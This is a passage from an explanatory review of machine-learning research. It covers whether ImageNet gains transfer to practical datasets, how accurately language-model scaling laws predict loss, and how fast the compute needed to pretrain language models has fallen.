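Most of the datasets in transfer studies come from the web, as ImageNet does. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead used six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each dataset and tuned the settings separately for every network and dataset. The networks differ mainly in architecture, and most learned from ImageNet's labels, so the results are evidence about ImageNet as a benchmark, not about self-supervised methods in particular.

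Across all 19 networks, those that scored higher on ImageNet tended to do better on the practical tasks. The relationship was much weaker among the 14 networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The table gives the slope of a straight line through those 14 networks' scores, which is how many points the practical score rises for each extra point on ImageNet. The last column includes two newer and stronger networks that Fang and colleagues added.

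| Dataset | Slope | Slope with two newer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A slope of 0.02 means ten more points on ImageNet go with only 0.2 more points on cassava leaves. The correlations were also low, from 0.05 to 0.44, but the slopes are better evidence because a correlation tends to shrink when researchers narrow the range of models, even if the underlying relationship stays the same.

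A flat line could also mean that the task has no room for improvement. This is likely for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. Scores on the eye disease dataset, however, could still improve. Fang and colleagues entered three of their networks in the public competition for that dataset, after adding training data and stronger image alterations. A ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on a scale of agreement with the clinicians' grades, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winning entry, which combined several models and other techniques, scored 0.936. More varied image alterations alone raised the score by about 0.03, so the gains came from work on the task itself and not from better ImageNet networks.

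Scores on other practical datasets were a better guide than ImageNet accuracy. For eye disease, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation between networks, while the average score on the other five datasets explained 71%. The average of the other five added information beyond ImageNet accuracy for every dataset except the satellite images.

A ResNet-50 trained on captions as part of CLIP scored 2.8 points lower on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet itself. It did better on proteins (0.705 vs. 0.672) and slightly better on camera traps, but worse on melanoma (0.935 vs. 0.952).

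### Do large gains predict transfer?

These failures may concern only small differences in ImageNet score, and large differences may still predict how a model will do on other tests. One way to check this is to count, across all pairs of methods with published scores, how often the one with the higher ImageNet score also does better on the other test. If ImageNet scores had no predictive value, this would happen about half the time.

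For the twelve methods in the lottery study, with ties left out, the counts are:

| Test set | Rank correlation with ImageNet | Pairs at least 3 points apart on ImageNet | Closer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 0.97 | 36 of 36 | 26 of 28 |
| V2 | 0.92 | 36 of 36 | 22 of 28 |
| Adversarial | 0.77 | 36 of 36 | 16 of 27 |
| Sketch | 0.62 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 29 |
| Rendition | 0.60 | 34 of 36 | 13 of 28 |

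A lead of 3 points or more on ImageNet almost always came with a lead on every variant, including the two on which DINO and SwAV did badly. For closer pairs, ImageNet scores predicted the order on Sketch and Rendition no better than chance.

The same count gives a less encouraging result for the 13 self-supervised networks that Ericsson and colleagues tested. The detection and recognition scores in this table are for frozen features.

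| Task | Pairs at least 3 points apart on ImageNet | Closer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, average of 11 datasets | 53 of 54 | 15 of 24 |
| Direction of surfaces, NYUv2 | 39 of 54 | 11 of 24 |
| Object detection, Pascal VOC | 37 of 54 | 9 of 24 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 31 of 54 | 10 of 24 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 24 of 54 | 10 of 24 |

Large leads on ImageNet nearly always carried over to recognition in ordinary photographs. They carried over to segmentation only slightly more often than chance would predict, and to skin lesions slightly less often than chance. The pairs of networks being compared overlap, so one unusual network can affect many of the comparisons. PCL-v1 alone accounts for 9 of the 23 failures in segmentation.

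The size of the gains follows the same pattern. The three best networks on ImageNet were on average 14 points ahead of the four weakest. They were 17 points ahead on the eleven recognition datasets, but only 1.4 points ahead in segmentation, 1.1 in detection and 0.9 on skin lesions. Even large ImageNet gains did not always carry over to the practical datasets. Networks that differed by up to 12 points on ImageNet did about equally well on cassava leaves and eye disease.

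The fast progress on ImageNet in 2019 and 2020 carried over to other tests of recognising everyday things. Between the original MoCo and SwAV, the average error on the eleven recognition datasets fell from 37.6% to 22.0%, a rate that would halve it in nine or ten months. That is close to the 11 months on ImageNet. But SwAV did worse than MoCo on skin lesions. The later gains with a ResNet-50 are harder to interpret, because SwAV and ReLICv2 are less than 2 points apart on ImageNet, and a lead that small predicts little about other tasks.

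A small gain on ImageNet can also come with a large gain on other tests. DINOv3 improved over DINOv2 far more on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones. Curating DINOv3's training images by clustering also improved species recognition and landmark retrieval far more than ImageNet accuracy.

The medical tests by Ericsson and Fang and their colleagues did not include DINOv2 or DINOv3, so they don't show how well these newer features work on medical images. ImageNet results can still be misleading for satellite images. Barseghyan and colleagues found that training on fewer distinct images improved results on Maxar but worsened them on ImageNet in longer runs.

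## Does the loss of a language model fall predictably as training grows?

The loss of a language model mostly falls predictably as training grows. When models train on fresh text, formulas fitted to small training runs usually predict the loss of larger ones to within a few percent. Predictions get worse when developers have to reuse text or change the balance between model size and data. Even an error of a few percent matters, because ten times the compute may lower the loss by less than 10%.

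### The two-variable scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used in training. The most widely used one for language models is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

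Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this law in 2022, in a study usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted the law, obtaining A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.817.

For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) and 20 billion training tokens (D), the size term is 482/1,350, or 0.357, and the data term is 2,085/5,863, or 0.356. The predicted loss is therefore 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so multiplying both N and D by √10, or 3.16, multiplies the compute by ten. The table repeats this step three times.

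| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.290 | 0.240 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.159 |
| 32 billion | 632 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 | 0.106 |

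The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.240 and the perplexity from 12.6 to 9.9. If the developer had used all the added compute for more parameters, the loss would have fallen only to 2.333, because the data term would have stayed at 0.356. Using it all for more tokens would have lowered the loss to 2.327.

### How Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave different advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. They found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's rule multiplies the parameters by 155 and the tokens by 6.5, while Chinchilla's multiplies each by 32.

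Developers at first followed Kaplan's advice and put most of their additional compute into larger models. After Chinchilla they moved towards smaller models trained on more text. According to the corrected constants, a developer who started from the first row of the table and increased compute a thousandfold would reach a loss of 2.059 under Kaplan's rule and 2.025 with an even split. The gap in loss is small, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 switching rules was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

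Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out. In a large model they hardly matter, but many of the models in that study were small. Pearce and Song estimate total size from the other parameters with

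total = others + 47,491 × others^(1/3)

By this formula, embeddings make up about 5% of all parameters in a model with 1 billion non-embedding parameters, half in a model with 10 million, and 83% in a model with 1 million. When non-embedding parameters grow tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5-fold, from 5.7 million to 20 million. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

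Pearce and Song checked whether this could account for Kaplan's exponent by simulating training runs with the Chinchilla law, using model sizes like Kaplan's and leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts. They got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings.

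Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and identified three causes of its disagreement with Chinchilla. One was leaving out the compute used by the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The others were the length of the warmup, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, and optimiser settings that needed tuning for each model size. Correcting all three made the results agree closely with Chinchilla. Both re-analyses thus identify the handling of parts of the network whose size depends on the vocabulary as a cause. Both also conclude that the learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, was not the main cause.

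Chinchilla's numbers also needed correcting. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the third, which fitted the two-variable law, gave a different result from the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published constants. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

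The original and corrected constants give almost exactly the same loss, 2.530, for the model in the first row of the table. For the last row, the original constants give 1.983 and the corrected ones give 2.025. The two sets differ far more in the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, this ratio is about 62 with the original constants and about 18 with the corrected ones, which is close to the usual rule of 20.

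Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts and found that Chinchilla's main results held despite sizeable errors. The trend in the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was most sensitive to additive or systematic errors. Kaplan's omission was systematic because it removed a larger share of parameters from small models than from large ones.

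### Predicting larger runs

A formula can fit the losses of past training runs well and still predict those of larger runs badly. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) therefore compared six formulas on nine collections of training runs, some of them on non-language tasks. In one set of tests, they held back roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute, fitted each formula to the rest, and used it to predict the losses of the runs they had held back.

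The formulas included the Chinchilla law, a version of it for repeated data, a nine-constant law called Farseer, and a new law from the same paper. The table shows the results for four collections of language models trained on each text only once. The errors are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, multiplied by 100, so they are close to percentages.

| Training runs | Chinchilla law | Repeated-data law | Farseer law | Bryant and Liu's law |
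|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Farseer | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| RefinedWeb, up to 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| RefinedWeb, Kaplan-style training | 9.8 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

The two remaining formulas did worst in all four rows. One predicts the loss from the amount of data alone, and the other combines model size, data and compute into a single number. Bryant and Liu's law did best in all four rows, and in 16 of 18 tests overall. They designed it themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The third row is weak evidence for any ranking because it includes only four held-back runs.

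In the worked example, a 2.3% error in predicted loss is equivalent to roughly doubling the compute of a model with a loss of 2.290, and a 5% error corresponds to a factor of about four in compute. A scaling law can therefore predict loss to within a few percent and still give a poor estimate of how much compute a developer needs.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the Chinchilla law's assumption that size and data act separately. Under that law, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. They estimated from the runs themselves that extra text helps larger models more, and allowed for this with one new constant, k:

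L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law, but their main fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. In one test they fitted both laws to smaller runs and used them to predict three runs of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute of the largest run in their main collection. The average error was 5.2% for the Chinchilla law and 0.7% for theirs.

The improvement was much smaller on seven large runs from the Farseer collection, where the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k came out close to 1, so the new law added little.

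A developer who always uses the same number of tokens per parameter may not need a two-variable law. Videau and colleagues fitted a separate power law in compute to each of 14 ratios in the Farseer collection and used it to predict the loss of the runs that used the most compute at that ratio. The average error was 1.0%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla law and 0.6% for their own law.

But runs at a single ratio say little about other ratios, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show. If D = rN and the two exponents are equal, the law becomes

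L = E + (A + B × r^(−α)) × N^(−α)

so the runs reveal only the sum in brackets. Suppose that α is 0.35 and r is 20. The constants A = 400 and B = 1,000 give a sum of 750, and A = 50 and B = 2,000 give 751, so the two versions fit equally well. At 200 tokens per parameter, the sums are 557 and 363, and the first version predicts a reducible loss 53% higher than the second.

Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, but they are often close enough to make fits along a fixed ratio of data to model size less reliable. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and compared laws fitted along fixed ratios with laws fitted to varied combinations of size and data. The varied designs predicted held-back runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their test for enough variety in the ratio, though usually not by much. Their models had at most 77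 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is less certain.

The fitting procedure can matter as much as the formula. Videau and colleagues tested the Farseer law on Farseer's own collection of runs, using it to predict runs with more text than those it was fitted to, and the average error was 4.1%. Bryant and Liu got an error of about 0.7% in a similar test. The two tests did not hold back identical runs, but differences in fitting may also explain part of the gap. Videau and colleagues acknowledge that the law, which has nine constants, is hard to fit, and Bryant and Liu restarted their fitting program many more times for it than for the other laws. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed over 50 papers and found that fitting choices can change a study's conclusions and that many papers don't report them fully.

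### When text must be repeated

The Chinchilla law does not distinguish repeated tokens from new ones. If D counts every token the model sees, the law predicts the same loss for 20 passes through 1 billion tokens as for one pass through 20 billion. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the law by replacing D with an effective number of tokens, to which each further pass through the same data adds less.

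Bryant and Liu separate the total number of tokens seen, T, from the number of different tokens, D:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The first two parts of h correspond to the two terms in the Chinchilla law. The third part represents overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't help with new text. This part grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀.

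Under this law, more compute eventually stops lowering the loss if the text stays the same. Bryant and Liu fitted it to Muennighoff's runs on web text, some of which passed through their data thousands of times. With the fitted constants and unlimited passes, the best model for 795 million unique tokens has about 600 million parameters and a loss of 3.05, and a larger model would do worse. With ten times as much text, the best size rises to about 3 billion parameters and the loss falls to 2.63. These figures are rough because several of the constants have wide confidence intervals.

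Predictions were less accurate for these runs than for most of the single-pass runs. The table uses the same error measure as before and includes tests that held back the runs with the most different text. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories.

| Held-back runs | Chinchilla law | Repeated-data law | Farseer law | Bryant and Liu's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, most compute | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
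| Web text, most different text | 10.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| TinyStories, most compute | 16.7 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| TinyStories, most different text | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

On TinyStories, Bryant and Liu's law predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute less accurately than even the Chinchilla law, so its overfitting term does not guarantee accurate predictions. Part of the error on web text may be noise, because in three cases runs with the same model size and data differed in loss by 0.17 to 0.36, about as much as the laws' typical errors.

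### Does lower loss mean more ability?

These laws predict the average loss on text similar to the training text. Bryant and Liu explicitly exclude performance on tasks from the scope of theirs. Some indirect evidence suggests that models with lower loss also do better on tasks. In the LLaMA families that Ho, Denain and colleagues studied, capability rose with the logarithm of compute, and larger training runs with the same recipe normally reach a lower loss too. But this doesn't show that two models with the same loss and different recipes will do equally well on tasks.

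One reason for caution is that the loss averages over all kinds of text. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the held-out text depend on arithmetic, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1. That would be a large improvement in arithmetic, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.01. For a model with a loss of 2.290, this is a change of 0.4%, smaller than most of the prediction errors above. A model could also lower its average loss by the same amount by predicting common phrases slightly better, with no gain in arithmetic.

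A task score can also jump while the loss falls smoothly. For example, a task may count a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. A model whose average loss on that answer is ℓ per token produces the whole answer with probability e^(−10ℓ).

| Loss per answer token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 61% |

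The loss halves at every step, but the score barely changes at first and then improves rapidly. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show a much smoother rise, from 45% to 95%. Some apparent jumps in ability may therefore come from the scoring rule, though they still matter to a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

### Steady progress or diminishing returns?

A power law can look like steady progress or like diminishing returns, depending on what one holds constant. In the first worked example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. If developers increase their compute fourfold every year, the reducible loss halves about every 2.8 years, even without better methods. This is steady progress in the same sense as an error rate that halves at regular intervals.

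In the same numbers, each additional unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The third tenfold increase requires a hundred times as much additional compute as the first, but lowers the loss by 0.106 instead of 0.240. Progress stays steady over time only if spending on compute, or the amount of compute that money buys, keeps growing exponentially.

The irreducible loss E also affects whether progress looks steady. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss against compute without this term. Their exponent of 0.057 means that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 12%, however low it already is. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, which include E, the three increases in the example lower it by 9.5%, 7.0% and 5.0%, and further increases lower it by even less.

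Existing runs do not determine the loss floor well. Videau and colleagues fitted two laws to their runs and got a floor of 1.75 with the Chinchilla law and 1.14 with their own law, which predicted larger runs better. They caution that none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the fit can't cleanly separate a permanent floor from a term that is still falling slowly. The two laws may therefore give similar predictions for the next tenfold increase in compute but disagree about how much the loss can fall in the long run.

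## How fast has the compute needed to pretrain a language model fallen?

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given loss fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year, halving about every eight months. This is the central estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but the true halving time could be anywhere from two months to nearly two years. Newer estimates range from factors of about 3 to about 60 a year. Most are higher because they use the test scores of finished models, which also reflect post-training and sometimes learning from stronger models.

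The scaling laws in the previous section hold the training method fixed and vary the scale. Measuring progress in methods requires the reverse.

### How the 2024 estimate works

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for over 400 language models on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, two collections of Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. They could use only models with a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, which left about 231. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

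They then fitted the scaling law with a time term, in which the passing of t years multiplies the size term by e^(−pt) and the data term by e^(−qt). This amounts to assuming that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

effective parameters = N × e^(pt/α)

effective tokens = D × e^(qt/β)

The number of parameters needed for a given loss therefore halves every (α/p) × ln 2 years. If α were 0.10 and p were 0.03, for example, it would halve every 2.3 years. The number of tokens needed halves every (β/q) × ln 2 years, and the two rates together give the halving time for compute.

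The researchers compared about 90 versions of the law. These differed in whether each text collection had its own constants or exponents, whether better methods saved parameters, tokens or both, and whether the exponents changed over time. The researchers tested each version by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting it to all the models except one, predicting the result for the missing one, and repeating this for every model. The version they chose has separate constants A and B for each text collection but shares its exponents and rates of progress across all three. Its average squared error was 0.0486. Another version had an error of 0.0485 but needed two more constants.

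The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions with changing exponents explained 88% to 91%, so these data can't show whether better methods save the same share of compute at every scale.

The chosen version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The second interval is wider because it includes some of the uncertainty about which version is right.

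The researchers tested whether progress had sped up by letting its rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, and trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after every date, but the difference was large only for 2017, and the test was too weak to detect modest changes.

The perplexities are not fully comparable, because the models split text into different tokens and the papers used different test settings. If authors adopted more favourable settings over the years, that would look like progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues think the improvements are too large for this to explain.

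### The value of the transformer

The researchers estimated the transformer's contribution by adding one constant that lowers the reducible loss of every transformer by the same percentage. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The resulting compute-equivalent gain is 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP.

With a halving time of 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals two years of average progress. The interval for the gain, 3.3 to 45.7, corresponds to between 14 months and almost four years. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data is equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress. The analysis did not control for the length of the test passages, and transformers may benefit more than recurrent networks from long ones.

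With transformers excluded, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means the compute needed was rising, so the remaining data, about half the total, were not enough to show whether it rose or fell.

### Better methods or more compute?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. The physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold, doubling roughly every six months. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in "effective compute", and growth in physical compute accounts for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale.

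The 22,000 figure depends heavily on the halving time. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, and the ends of the 95% interval for the halving time give factors of about 190 and 17 million. No comparison in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000.

A second calculation divides the fall in perplexity between more compute and better methods. Suppose perplexity fell from 100 to 20. More compute with the old methods would have lowered it to 40, and better methods with the old compute would have lowered it to 70. Compute then contributes 60 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, while methods contribute 30 if added first and 20 if added second. The Shapley value of each is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 55 points (69%) for compute and 25 points (31%) for methods.

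The table gives the results for some pairs of models. "Scale" combines parameters and training text.

| Earlier model | Later model | Scale | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
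| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs examined, scale accounts for roughly 60% to 95% of the improvement. The fitted law assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so the share for methods falls whenever developers increase compute faster, as they did around 2018. The low shares for methods in the last two rows therefore don't show that invention slowed after 2018.

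### Why three intervals circulate

Three different intervals for the same 8-month estimate are in use. Converting them to the same units shows that two are almost identical.

| Where it appears | As published | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's summary of the study | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 5 to 14 months | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Conference abstract | 2 to 22 months (90%) | 2 to 22 months | 1.5 to 64 |
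| Epoch AI's later list of estimates | 1.5 to 64 times a year (95%) | 2 to 21 months | 1.5 to 64 |

The first interval is a rounded version of the original 4.5 to 14.3 months. Anson Ho explains in the article that contains the list, written for Epoch AI in February 2026, that the interval of 1.5 to 64 comes from updated data and that the central estimate stayed the same. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues do not explain the wider interval in their conference abstract, but the updated data are a likely reason, since its range matches the one in Ho's article apart from rounding. It is unclear why one is a 90% interval and the other a 95% interval. Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the code, which changed the numbers only slightly.

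The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the narrow interval, giving a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year and attributing it to a 2024 study. That matches the original interval, which converts to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The wider interval, which includes rates ten times as high, is safer to quote.

### Later estimates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. If horizons depend on effective compute through a power law with exponent ε, then

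growth in efficiency = (growth in horizon)/ε − growth in compute

with all growth rates continuous. They put ε at 0.454 and the growth in efficiency at 1.265, or a factor of 3.5 a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year, so these numbers imply that compute grew at about 1.35, or nearly fourfold a year. The answer depends strongly on ε. With the same growth in horizon and compute, an ε of 0.35 would give a factor of 7.7 a year, and 0.55 would give 2.2. Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

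*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) combines capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, with compute figures from Epoch AI. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, depending on the level, with a median of 16. The average was 57 when weighted by his judgement of which levels to trust.

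The rate of 30,000 comes from a line that starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3's release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by estimate. That short gap inflates the rate, as it did with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is more reliable.

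*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression on 809 models to separate the effects of compute, release period and developer on MMLU-Pro scores. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

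The table sets these beside the results from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who combined 38 tests into one capability scale.

| Estimate | Scores used | Models from | Method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on three text collections | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time term | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 2019–2025 | Growth in horizon and compute | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
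| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | October 2022 – March 2025 | Regression with developer effects | about 3.5 | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 38 tests | up to 2025 | Effect of compute from three LLaMA families | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Same, second fit | 38 tests | up to 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Same, direct observation | 38 tests | up to 2025 | Lines on a graph | 10 | 2 to 400 (across lines) |
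| Scher, median | Ten tests | March 2023 – September 2025 | Lines on a graph | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (across lines) |
| Same, weighted average | Ten tests | March 2023 – September 2025 | Lines on a graph | 57 | 2 to 30,000 (across lines) |
| Same, overall judgement | His own and earlier results | | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Published estimates | | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

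The last column mixes statistical intervals, ranges of results and personal judgement, so their widths are not directly comparable. Anson Ho's guess covers all training, including post-training, and he calls the evidence for it shoddy.

Three estimates fall near 3 or 4 times a year, but they are rates for different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements of the same quantity would be. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists all three. The 8-month halving time is based on pretraining loss. The rate of about 4 times a year is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Gundlach and colleagues derived a rate of about 3 from the falling price of running open models, which tracks the cost of using a finished model.

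### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods when compute stays the same.

Suppose that a leading model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and that catch-up cuts the compute needed to match it by a factor of 20 each year. A year later, another developer can match the model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. But if the leader uses 10^25 FLOP again, it might not get the model that 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced a year earlier, because the follower has advantages that the leader lacks. The follower knows that the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can often train on text generated by the leading model.

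Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because the models needed for the comparison already exist. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training models with old methods and modern amounts of compute, which hardly anyone does.

Mertens and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters, because the models and the test stay the same. Shared progress reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold a year. But the least compute a major developer used to reach a score of 15% (corrected for guessing) fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. If these falls took about two years, the yearly rates are about 7-fold and 90-fold.

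The two larger rates are based on the most efficient model at each date, so they also reflect specialised models, the best developers and luck. Efficiency varied widely even within companies. After allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which probably overstates its share of progress. They compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which they treat as the best model of their first period, and find that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. But the stronger GPT-4 also came out in that period, so the comparison starts well below the real frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, or only about 56-fold over two and a half years.

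Ho, Denain and colleagues attribute more of the progress to better methods. On their scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that with compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3, or a little over half. The 0.3 estimate depends on the same uncertain effect of compute as their yearly factor.

### Distilled models and test scores

Distillation helps developers catch up to an existing model with less compute, but it doesn't help them build a better one with the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models. Scher included them, which suits his question because followers will normally use whatever models exist. The difference may matter less than it seems, because developers often don't disclose distillation, and Scher reports that including known cases changed Ho, Denain and colleagues' results little.

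Test scores can also rise faster than general ability, because developers may choose training data that resemble popular tests, and test questions can leak into training text. The measured rate then depends on the test, as in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Shared progress there amounted to a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro (about 3.5 times a year) and 11 on a set of hard mathematics problems (about 4.4 times a year).

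A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate than most of the capability estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, an older test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

### What post-training adds

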